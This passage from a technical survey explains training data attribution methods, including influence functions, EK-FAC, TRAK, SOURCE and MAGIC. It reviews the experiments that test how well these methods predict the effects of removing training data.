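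$y$ is the network's output, $J$ holds the first derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters, and $H_y$ is the curvature of the loss as a function of the output. $G$ is the average of the first term over the training set. The second term contains the curvature of the network itself, so leaving it out amounts to treating the network as linear in its parameters. The omitted term is small on examples the model fits well, because the slope $\partial L/\partial y_j$ is then close to zero.

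$G$ never has negative curvature because squared error and cross-entropy are both convex in the network's output. Its curvature can still be zero, so it needs damping too.

### Iterative solvers

Koh and Liang computed the product with LiSSA, an algorithm that improves a guess step by step. If $g$ is the query's gradient and $u_k$ the current guess, each step is

$$u_{k+1}=u_k-\alpha\left[(G+\lambda I)u_k-g\right]$$

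where $\alpha$ is the step size. The guess stops changing when the bracket is zero, which happens when $u=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g$. Software can compute $Gu_k$ from a small random batch of training examples without forming $G$. LiSSA runs the procedure several times and averages the results to reduce the noise from the batches.

The number of steps needed depends on how much the curvature varies across directions. Steps must be small enough not to overshoot in the direction with the greatest curvature, so directions with little curvature converge slowly. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a starting guess of zero, a direction whose curvature plus damping is 1 reaches 99.9% of its final value in 10 steps. A direction where that sum is 0.001 reaches only 39% after 1,000 steps and needs about 9,200 to reach 99%.

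Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. The whole calculation must be repeated for each query. Stopping early, after $J$ steps, has roughly the effect of adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. In the example, that is an extra 0.002 after 1,000 steps, so a user who sets a small $\lambda$ may in effect be using a much larger one without realizing it.

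Conjugate gradient is an older solver that chooses each step so that it does not undo the progress of earlier ones. It usually needs far fewer steps, but it assumes that the matrix stays the same throughout. Computing the matrix from a new random batch at each step breaks this assumption, and using the full training set each time takes a lot of computation.

### EK-FAC

EK-FAC fits a simplified version of $G$ once and reuses it for every query. It relies on the structure of the gradient within a layer. If a layer receives the input vector $a$, and $d$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for its weight matrix is $d\,a^\top$. The calculation has four steps:

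1. Ignore all curvature between different layers, which leaves one block of $G$ per layer.
2. Assume that $a$ and $d$ are independent. The block then factors into a Kronecker product $A\otimes Y$, with $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $Y=\mathbb{E}[dd^\top]$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million each.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $A$ and $Y$. Combined in pairs, they give a set of directions for the layer's weights.
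4. Measure the average squared gradient along each of these directions and use it as the curvature there. To apply the inverse to a vector, express the vector in these directions, divide each component by its curvature plus $\lambda$, and convert back.

Step 4 corrects the amount of curvature in each direction but not the directions themselves. More data or compute does not remove the errors from the first two steps. Convolutional layers require further assumptions about how gradients at different positions in an image are related. The method covers only linear and convolutional layers, not attention or normalisation operations.

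### TRAK and random projection

TRAK shortens the gradients instead of simplifying the matrix. For a classifier, the behaviour is the log-odds of the correct label, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. TRAK computes the gradient of the log-odds for each training example and multiplies it by a random matrix, which gives a vector $\phi_i$ of perhaps 512 numbers. This random projection approximately preserves the dot products between gradients. For a ResNet-9 and 50,000 images, it reduces the storage for gradients from about 400 gigabytes to 0.1 gigabytes.

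With $\phi_q$ as the query's projected gradient and $p_i$ as the probability of example $i$'s correct label, the score from one model is

$$\tau_i=\phi_q^\top\Big(\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,\phi_j\phi_j^\top\Big)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

The matrix in brackets has only 512 rows and columns, so a computer can invert it directly. The last factor shrinks the scores of examples the model already predicts confidently. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows that $\phi_i(1-p_i)$ is the negative projected loss gradient, and that the bracket is $n$ times the projected Gauss-Newton matrix. TRAK is therefore an influence function calculated in a compressed space.

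### Tests on deep networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how well influence estimates predict retraining as networks grow. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because a network for it is small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They deleted one flower at a time, continued training from the finished weights, and measured the change in loss on the test flower with the highest loss. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured changes when the network was trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. Replacing the exact Hessian with a stochastic solver made little difference, so the solver was not the main cause of these errors.

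They then trained larger networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They retrained each network with one training image left out at a time, for the 40 images with the highest estimated influence. The table gives rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss, with the smallest networks at the top.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
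|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, correlations fall as the networks get deeper. Removing weight decay lowers every correlation on MNIST but raises three of the five on CIFAR-10, so it does not reliably improve the estimates. Each correlation comes from one test image and only 40 deletions, so values below about 0.31 are hard to distinguish from chance, and the order of the three deepest networks on MNIST may be due to chance.

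The result also depends on which images the test includes. For the small CNN with weight decay, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. The correlations dropped sharply when Basu and colleagues replaced the top-ranked training images with images near the 30th percentile of influence. The scores could order the most influential images but were much less reliable further down the ranking.

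On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, correlations were below 0.15. The retraining results were also unreliable. Training the original ResNet-50 for two more epochs (passes through the data) without deleting anything changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one training image.

### How much of the fragility comes from the test

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the correlation, and attribute the earlier trend to a lack of repetition. Their experiment was not an exact copy, because they deleted the 40 flowers with the highest loss, retrained only the last layer, and calculated influence from that layer's parameters alone. A non-significant result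 also does not prove that size has no effect, but the trends with depth and width on Iris are too uncertain to support a general rule.

The correlation did drop again on larger networks. Over ten repeats, it was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, not for LeNet or VGG13. Epifano and colleagues give three reasons why this may reflect problems with the test as much as with the estimates.

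The retraining test continues training from the finished weights and assumes that the model stays near the same minimum. On Iris the test loss settled smoothly, but on MNIST it jumped during retraining, which suggests that the model had left the minimum. Basu and colleagues had found similar correlations whether they retrained from the finished weights or from scratch, but this does not hold for every network, since Bae and colleagues measured large differences between the results of the two approaches.

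The second reason is that one example matters less in a larger dataset. Deleting one flower from Iris changes the weights on the data by 1/150, while deleting one digit from MNIST changes them by 1/60,000. The true effect of a deletion therefore shrinks as the dataset grows, but the randomness of training does not shrink with it.

Their third objection is to rank correlation. They show two models with correlations of about 0.85, but the estimates closely follow the true changes in loss for only one of them and are far off for the other. This is a good reason to also report errors in the size of the estimates, but it does not make rank correlation a bad test of a ranking.

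Regularisation helped on Iris in both papers, and both found low agreement on larger networks. We can't tell from either experiment how much of that disagreement comes from bad influence estimates and how much from noisy retraining. The scores may still contain useful information, but the low correlations show that an untested score for a single deletion from a large network shouldn't be relied on. Both papers suggest studying groups of examples, whose effects are larger and easier to measure.

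### Removing groups

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well influence functions predict the effects of groups of training examples in logistic regression, where the Hessian is reliable. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Some groups shared a feature or formed a cluster, some were random, and others contained examples with high influence on a test item. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions were often much too small.

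As with single deletions, the size is wrong because the influence function keeps the curvature of the full training set. A Newton step corrects this by using the Hessian of the remaining data. In the toy example, deleting 3 and 10 halves the curvature, and dividing the estimate of −1.25 by 1/2 gives −2.5, the exact answer. On four of the real datasets, the Newton step also came close to the actual effects, with somewhat larger errors for hospital readmissions. The Newton step takes much more computation because each group needs its own inverse Hessian.

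The ranking of groups stays the same if deletion reduces the curvature by a similar proportion for every group. Otherwise it can change, as it can for single examples with different leverages. Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets in which the ranking changed in this way, and others in which some predictions had the wrong sign. Stronger regularisation limits the problem, because deleting examples does not remove the penalty's contribution to the curvature. Koh and colleagues could not explain why the predictions were so much better on real datasets than the theory guarantees.

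The method also worked on naturally occurring groups. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs written by paid workers, the predicted effect of removing each worker's examples had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the actual effect. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence. Koh and colleagues retrained the model without the most prolific worker's 35,000 examples and report that the result confirmed the prediction. The paper leaves open whether the same pattern holds for neural networks.

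### More accurate inverse products

In a neural network, the approximate inverse adds its own error. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, reduce it with a method called ASTRA, which combines EK-FAC with an iterative solver. If $P$ is the EK-FAC approximation of $G$, each step is

$$u_{k+1}=u_k-\alpha(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\left[(G+\lambda I)u_k-g\right]$$

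where $\tilde\lambda$ is the damping added to $P$. The bracket is the same as in LiSSA, so the process aims at the same answer. The factor in front enlarges the steps in directions with little curvature, which then converge much sooner. Starting from zero with $\alpha=1$ and $\tilde\lambda=\lambda$, the first step gives the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, and a step size of 0.01 worked in all four settings where they compared it with the plain solver. The best step size for the plain solver ranged from 0.01 to 1.

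ASTRA's accuracy was measured with the linear datamodeling score, here the rank correlation between its predictions and the outputs of models retrained on random halves of the data. Those outputs were averaged over several seeds, which for the language model GPT-2 meant fine-tuning 1,000 models. ASTRA scored around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the attributions from several trained models often raised this to 0.6. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the averaged version scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. At least some of the poor results for convolutional networks therefore came from a bad approximation of the inverse rather than from influence functions themselves.

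In another experiment, on MNIST and FashionMNIST, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues kept only the directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold, and lowered the threshold from 0.1 to 0.00001. The score improved as they included directions with less curvature. This counts against the proposal by Schioppa and colleagues to invert only the directions with the most curvature. Since low-curvature directions converge last in LiSSA, the result also explains why stopping it early is harmful.

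### Sampling instead of inverting

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse altogether. Their method makes many small random changes to the finished model and checks whether the losses on a training example and on the query rise and fall together:

1. Start from the trained weights and take small gradient steps on random batches. Add random noise at each step, along with a pull of strength $\gamma$ back towards the starting point.
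2. At each step, record the loss on every training example and every query.
3. Score each training example by the covariance between its loss and the query's loss, with the sign reversed.

If weights that fit the example badly also fit the query badly, the covariance is positive and the score is negative. Upweighting the example should then lower the query's loss. For a model with a well-behaved minimum, the leading term of this score is the damped influence function, with $\gamma$ as the damping. Sampling can also capture effects that a quadratic approximation misses, but the user still has to choose $\gamma$, the step size and the amount of noise.

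On CIFAR-10, the sampling method matched EK-FAC. It scored lower when Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a small language model. After a wide search for good settings, the method's linear datamodeling score was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity, though the standard deviations were all above 0.1. They attribute the weaker result to the difficulty of sampling well in language models. On the largest model they timed, which has 2.8 billion parameters, the method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of queries, but they did not check its accuracy by retraining at that size.

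Repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment with five seeds changed the scores substantially, but sampling, EK-FAC and gradient similarity stayed close to one another within each seed. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the benchmark is unreliable or influence functions do not capture the true effect of individual examples. Another possible cause is that they computed influence scores from a model trained for eight epochs but tested them on models trained for one.

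The two methods can also disagree about whether an example helps. For a photograph of a lemon, sampling rated training images of oranges helpful, while EK-FAC rated them harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right at different levels of detail, since the oranges may help a model recognise fruit but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. Only retraining without the oranges would show which effect is larger.

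### Choosing the damping and other settings

Wang, Deng and colleagues measured how much such settings matter across six attribution methods, using 50 retrained models for each test. Raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the linear datamodeling score of influence functions computed with conjugate gradient. Scores from the fifth epoch of training worked best for a small network on MNIST but did badly for a ResNet-9. Longer training sometimes made the scores less accurate, and the researchers could not explain why.

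The effect of projection length also depends on damping. Park and colleagues had found that TRAK sometimes became less accurate when the projected gradients were longer, although longer vectors preserve more information. The cause turned out to be too little damping, because adding dimensions brings the matrix closer to having no inverse. TRAK did badly with 8,192 dimensions and little damping, but with enough damping, the longer vectors gave better results.

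A user could tune the damping by retraining many models, but avoiding that expense is the main reason for using an influence function. Wang, Deng and colleagues therefore propose a rule that needs only the finished model. Let $F$ be the average outer product of the training gradients, which serves as another approximation of the Hessian, and $g$ the gradient of the query's log-odds. For each candidate $\lambda$, compute

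$$\xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}},\qquad t_k=g^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-k}Fg$$

Then average $\xi$ over a set of test queries and choose the $\lambda$ whose average is closest to 0.5.

The inverse multiplies a direction with curvature $\sigma$ by $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$. The ratio $\xi$ is the weighted mean of these factors divided by their root mean square, with more weight on directions that matter to the query. It is close to 1 when damping is strong enough to make all the factors nearly equal, and close to 0 when damping is weak and a few directions have very large factors. For example, if a tenth of the weight is on directions multiplied by 1,000 and the rest is on directions multiplied by 1, $\xi$ is about 0.32.

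The target of 0.5 is a rule of thumb, because the theory compares $\xi$ with another quantity that does require retraining, and the rule leaves that quantity out. In tests on six combinations of model, data and projection, the chosen damping clearly beat no damping and was often close to the best value. Targets of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. The rule also worked for TRAK. But it is designed to give a high linear datamodeling score, so the same damping may not be best for another task, such as finding mislabelled examples.

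### Warning signs

The simplest check that requires no retraining is to recompute the scores with ten times more damping and ten times less, and compare the top 100 examples. If the lists have little in common, the ranking depends heavily on directions with little curvature, where the estimates are least certain. A stable ranking doesn't prove that the scores are accurate. With very strong damping, $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is almost a multiple of the identity matrix, so the method reduces to gradient similarity and changing $\lambda$ further hardly affects the order.

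The random parts of the calculation need a similar check. With an iterative solver, the user can double the number of steps and draw new batches. EK-FAC estimates curvature from labels sampled from the model, and Kreer and colleagues sometimes got different results when they reran it with the same settings.

Another bad sign is that the same few training examples top the list for every query. The score is a dot product, so its size is the length of the training example's gradient, times the length of the vector $u$ computed for the query, times the cosine of the angle between them. For any one query, $u$ is the same for all examples. An example whose gradient is 50 times longer than average therefore outscores an example with a gradient of average length and a cosine of 1 if its own cosine exceeds 0.02. A user can check for this by comparing the top lists for unrelated queries and calculating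 the rank correlation between score size and gradient length.

Examples with long gradients tend to score high on many queries, and dividing by the gradient's length removes this advantage. The covariance scores of Kreer and colleagues similarly favour examples whose loss varies a lot, so they use correlations instead to compare examples. Either change makes the top list more specific to the query, but the scores no longer estimate the effect of deleting an example. A long gradient can be a sign of real influence, since a mislabelled example may strongly affect the model on many queries. To test whether the examples that recur across queries are influential, the user can retrain without them and compare the effect with that of deleting the same number of similar examples at random.

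## Estimating influence by following the training run

An influence function computed from the finished model gives an example the same score whether training used it in the first step or the last. The timing can matter a great deal, because training on a second dataset may overwrite much of what the model learned from the first. Trajectory-based attribution accounts for this by following an example's effect from the update that used it through all later updates.

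### From one update to the final model

Suppose each training step subtracts from the parameters the learning rate $\eta_t$ times the average gradient over a batch of $B$ examples. If we leave the example $z$ out of the batch at step $k$, the parameters after that step differ from those in the original run by $\delta=\frac{\eta_k}{B}\nabla L(z,\theta_k)$.

At the next step, the original and altered runs compute their gradients from slightly different parameters. The gradients differ by about $H_t\delta$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. The difference between the runs therefore becomes $\delta-\eta_tH_t\delta$, or $(I-\eta_tH_t)\delta$. Every later step multiplies it by another factor of this kind, so after the last of $T$ steps the difference is

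$$\Delta\theta_T\approx\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,\nabla L(z,\theta_k)$$

The dot product of $\Delta\theta_T$ with the query's gradient at the final parameters predicts how much the query changes. If training used $z$ several times, we add up the contributions from each use.

With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the difference by 0.9 in a direction with curvature 1, so only 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps. In a direction with curvature 0.001, 99.5% remains. Where the curvature is −1, the difference grows by 10% per step and is 117 times larger after 50 steps. An example's effect therefore fades in some directions during training, persists in others and can also grow.

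Computing the product exactly seems to require the parameters from every training step. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, nobody had done this by 2024 for a model with more than about 300,000 parameters.

### What TracIn drops and SOURCE averages

TracIn omits the product, which amounts to assuming that later updates don't change an example's effect. In the direction with curvature 1, it would count the full initial effect of an example used 50 steps before the end, even though that effect has almost disappeared. TracIn has been useful for finding mislabelled examples and choosing fine-tuning data, but its scores have no clear connection to the effect of removing an example.

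SOURCE, the method introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, keeps the product but simplifies it. It divides training into a few segments and replaces the Hessians, the example's gradients and the learning rates in each segment with their averages, $\bar H$, $\bar g$ and $\bar\eta$. It estimates the first two averages from saved checkpoints, using EK-FAC for the Hessian. If a segment has $K$ steps, an effect from an earlier segment passes through it by the factor

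$$\bar S=\exp(-\bar\eta K\bar H)$$

and the segment adds a new effect proportional to

$$\bar r=\left(I-\exp(-\bar\eta K\bar H)\right)\bar H^{-1}\bar g$$

In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the second formula multiplies the gradient by $(1-e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma})/\sigma$. For 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, this factor is about 1 when the curvature is 1, the same as in an undamped influence function. When the curvature is 0.001, the factor is about 10, compared with 1,000 without damping, because 100 steps of that size cannot move the model any further. A damped influence function with $\lambda=1/(\bar\eta K)=0.1$ gives similar factors, 0.91 and 9.9. Stopping training early therefore has a similar effect to damping, and users can use the learning rate and number of steps to choose a value for $\lambda$ that they would otherwise have to guess.

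Tests of SOURCE used six checkpoints in three segments and models of up to 120 million parameters. With scores from a single training run, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining on random subsets better than TracIn, TRAK or influence functions with EK-FAC. With scores averaged over ten runs, it was the best predictor on every task except a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. It was especially useful for networks trained for only three epochs on partly corrupted data, where influence functions did worse than TracIn. When networks were trained on one set of images and then another, it also did well at tracing the final model's behaviour to the first set. No method reliably predicted the effect of removing a single example.

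### What MAGIC computes exactly

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative without averaging or approximating the Hessian. They give every training example a weight of 1 and differentiate the query with respect to those weights through the whole training run. The calculation uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which works backwards:

1. Compute the query's gradient with respect to the final training state, which includes the parameters and anything the optimiser remembers from earlier steps.
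2. Load the state and batch from the step before. Work out how the weight of each example in the batch affected the query through that step, and add the result to the example's score.
3. Convert the gradient into one with respect to this earlier state, and repeat until the start of training.

REPLAY stores a few states and recomputes the rest, so its memory use grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. In practice, one query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

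MAGIC applies to one particular run. The models retrained to check its scores use the same seed as that run, which removes retraining noise from the test. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, retrained a ResNet-9, and measured a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.96 for MAGIC and about 0.25 for the best competing method. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the other methods did no better than chance. The test favours MAGIC somewhat, since the other methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, are designed to predict the average over many runs. But MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, which neither of the others did.

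Exact differentiation works well only if training is smooth, meaning a small change in the weights on the data changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. The Adam optimiser, for instance, takes a square root whose slope grows without limit near zero, so Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant inside the root. They also suggest training for a few hundred steps before attribution begins, although the scores then exclude data used in those steps.

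MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, so studying many predictions takes a lot of computation. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one pass can handle any weighted combination of queries, so the average loss on a test set requires only one. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC in a similar way to estimate how changing each demonstration's weight would affect the performance of a policy trained by imitation.

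Separate scores for each query are harder to get with little compute. For 500 queries, Chen and colleagues ran 50 well-chosen combinations and estimated the individual scores from them. These estimates had an LDS of 0.34 for a ResNet-9 and 0.39 for a small language model, compared with 0.91 and 0.995 for 500 exact passes. Doubling the number of combinations raised the LDS to only 0.45 and 0.55.

### Three classes of error

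A trajectory method can fail because it follows the wrong training procedure or because it approximates the right one badly. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, separate these causes. Their target is the effect of leaving an example out of one update while everything else stays the same, which they measure by rerunning training. This is narrower than removing the example from the whole run. They divide the error into three classes:

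- **Configuration error** arises when the formula does not match the real optimiser, batches, order of the data or learning-rate schedule.
- **Algorithm error** comes from approximations, mainly from treating each update as linear.
- **System error** comes from rounding and from hardware that gives slightly different results each time. It affects retraining too, and was small in their experiments.

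The largest configuration error comes from the optimiser. The product formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train most modern language models with AdamW. For each parameter, AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. Its update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_tw)\,\theta_t-\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+c}$$

where $w$ is the weight decay, $c$ is a small constant, and the hats mark a correction for the averages' starting value of zero.

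Because $m$ is an average over time, an example keeps affecting the parameters after the step that used it. With the common decay rate of 0.9, only a tenth of a new gradient enters the average immediately, and about 65% of the gradient's direct effect has been applied after ten steps. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ also rescales each parameter's update separately. If one parameter's gradients are usually around 0.01 and another's around 1, AdamW moves both by similar amounts. The formula for plain gradient descent would understate an example's effect on the first parameter by a factor of 100 relative to the second. The example also changes $v$, which changes the size of later updates.

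Deng and colleagues therefore derive AdamW-influence, which follows the effect on $m$, $v$ and the parameters together. It takes about three times as much memory and computation as SGD-influence, the version for plain gradient descent. To save memory on large models, they follow random subsets of the parameters and average the results. The table gives Spearman correlations between predicted and measured effects for models trained with AdamW.

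| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.242 | 0.294 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
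| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.000002 | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

AdamW-influence is better in every row, but the relative gains can be misleading. The largest gain, 500%, is for the convolutional network, whose correlation rises from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still almost none. GPT-2 improves from 0.480 to 0.842 at its lowest learning rate, while Llama only reaches 0.276 at its highest. Some of the remaining error may come from following only a small subset of Llama's parameters. The runs were also short, lasting between 48 and 78 steps judging by their batch sizes and amounts of data, so even the good results are little evidence of how well the method works for training runs of many thousands of steps.

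The improvement comes from matching the optimiser. When Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected network with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence reached 0.707, while AdamW-influence reached only 0.047.

### Why error grows, and how to estimate it

When the method assumes the same optimiser that was used in training, most of the remaining error lies in the predicted change to the parameters. The method uses a linear approximation of each update, and a higher learning rate extends that approximation over a larger step. The error from each step carries through all later updates, which add errors of their own. Examples used near the end of training have fewer steps in which to accumulate error. For these examples, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on handwritten digits.

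For GPT-2, doubling the number of training examples, and therefore the number of steps, cut the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 0.00001. Lowering the learning rate just to get a better correlation would be a mistake, though, because it produces a different model from the one the developer wants to understand.

Deng and colleagues also estimate which examples have the largest errors without retraining. If $\delta_t$ is the predicted difference in the parameters at step $t$, the new error in parameter $i$ has a size of roughly

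$$|r_{t,i}|\sim\eta_t\left(\frac{\|\delta_t\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}}+\frac{[H_t\delta_t]_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}}\right)$$

The estimate is the sum of these errors over the remaining steps. Both terms contain squares because a linear approximation leaves out second-order effects, so doubling the difference between the runs quadruples the new error. The formula uses only quantities from the original run, but it requires one extra Hessian-vector product per step.

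For two networks trained on handwritten digits, each at two learning rates, the error estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors. The estimates can therefore flag examples whose scores deserve less trust. But the formula gives only a rough size for the error in the parameters, and a large error there may hardly affect a particular query, so the estimates are not error bars for the scores.

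The same trade-off appears when researchers use attribution to choose data during training. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. Deng and colleagues scored candidate examples by their predicted effect on validation loss $K$ steps later. For a small network, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

### An arithmetic test over a full run

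In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch. Half of the training data was web text, and half was arithmetic in four formats, which they call families: worked examples, isolated facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", verbal descriptions and code. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The query was the loss on the solutions to 200 test problems of the missing kind.

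The team tried attribution over a full run only on the smaller model, and it failed. The gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% multiplies it by about $10^{53}$, but the largest single-precision number is near $10^{38}$, so 44.7% of the scores were not finite. The team then clipped the gradient during the backward pass. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 and 0.168 for two seeds, neither distinguishable from chance. With only 12 retrained models per seed, the test could have missed a moderate correlation. The clipped scores are no longer exact derivatives, because clipping changes how much different parts of training count.

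Shorter stretches worked much better. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model, trained each for 100 more steps on new data, and estimated influence over only those steps. They checked the scores by removing 1% of the text blocks and retraining from the same checkpoint, 48 times for each 100-step window. The last three columns of the table show how common each kind of data was among the most helpful 5% of blocks, relative to its share of the window.

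| Test problems solved at start | Median LDS | Worked examples | Isolated facts | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 2.83 | 2.13 | 0.22 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 2.64 | 2.14 | 0.16 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 2.10 | 2.40 | 0.21 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 1.44 | 1.63 | 0.77 |

Gradient similarity at the starting checkpoint gave LDS values of 0.21 and 0.13 on the two larger-model windows where the team tried it. So following the later updates mattered even over 100 steps.

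The scores were usable only over short windows. In the smaller model, windows with 256 blocks per step had an LDS of 0.57 to 0.94 at 100 steps, 0.28 at 200 and −0.08 at 400. Windows of 25 steps with 512 blocks per step reached 0.97 to 0.99. Since most windows with larger batches also had fewer steps, it is unclear whether the larger batches or the fewer steps made the scores more accurate.

The accurate scores did not carry over to other runs. When the team changed the batch size, optimiser or damping and rescored the same blocks, the rankings had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Rankings from different seeds agreed no better. A block that ranks among the most helpful in one run is therefore not a reliable choice for the next.

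Patterns across the four families were more stable. Worked examples and isolated facts were overrepresented among the most helpful blocks in different runs, but also among the most harmful blocks by similar amounts, so the scores showed which families had strong effects but not whether a family was useful overall. Deleting each family and retraining for eight epochs measured its overall usefulness. Without worked examples the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after deleting the same number of random blocks. Without isolated facts it solved 126, without code 139 and without verbal descriptions about 144. Ranking the families by these losses gave the same order as ranking them by their share of the most helpful blocks, but ranking them by their share of the most harmful blocks would have given that order too. Part of the effect of worked examples may come from their format,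 which matched the test.

### Why an exact derivative can predict removal badly

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, but removing the example changes its weight from 1 to 0. Suppose the query depends on the weight $u$ as $\sin(1000(u-1))/1000$. The slope at $u=1$ is exactly 1, so the derivative predicts that removal will lower the query by 1. The query actually never moves more than 0.001 from its original value, because it oscillates and its slope stays near 1 only for changes in $u$ much smaller than removal.

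Long training runs can produce such ripples when small differences grow from step to step. The largest finite score in the failed arithmetic run was about $5\times10^{30}$, which would mean that removing one block of text changes the loss by that amount. No real model's loss could change that much. Better numerical precision would prevent the overflow but would not make the prediction more plausible. In the 400-step windows, growth at the full run's rate would enlarge the gradient only about sixfold, so a poor straight-line approximation is a more likely cause of their failure than overflow.

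A derivative also becomes less useful as we remove more data. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, MAGIC's LDS for a ResNet-9 fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the images instead of 1%. For the fine-tuned language model, the LDS stayed above 0.99, so how much data we can remove before the estimates get worse differs between training procedures.

Ilyas and Engstrom's definition of smoothness suggests a direct check, which is to reduce the weight of a group of examples slightly, retrain with the same random choices, and then repeat with twice the reduction. If the effect on the query does not roughly double, no sum of individual scores is likely to predict the effect of removing the group.

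### Influence that changes during training

An influence score that is accurate for one stage of training may have the wrong sign for another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied a small linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. It first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds. In the first stage, training on a dog lowers the network's loss on a sparrow, because both are animals. Later it raises that loss, because the network now has to tell them apart. Retraining without the dog and comparing the losses throughout training confirmed the change in sign.

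Influence can also peak while the model moves from one stage to the next. Lee, Smith and colleagues measure influence with the sampling method of Kreer and colleagues, which uses the covariance between the losses on two examples. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the sampled models is in the old stage and the rest in the new one. The difference between the stages adds

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_i-\mu'_i)(\mu_j-\mu'_j)$$

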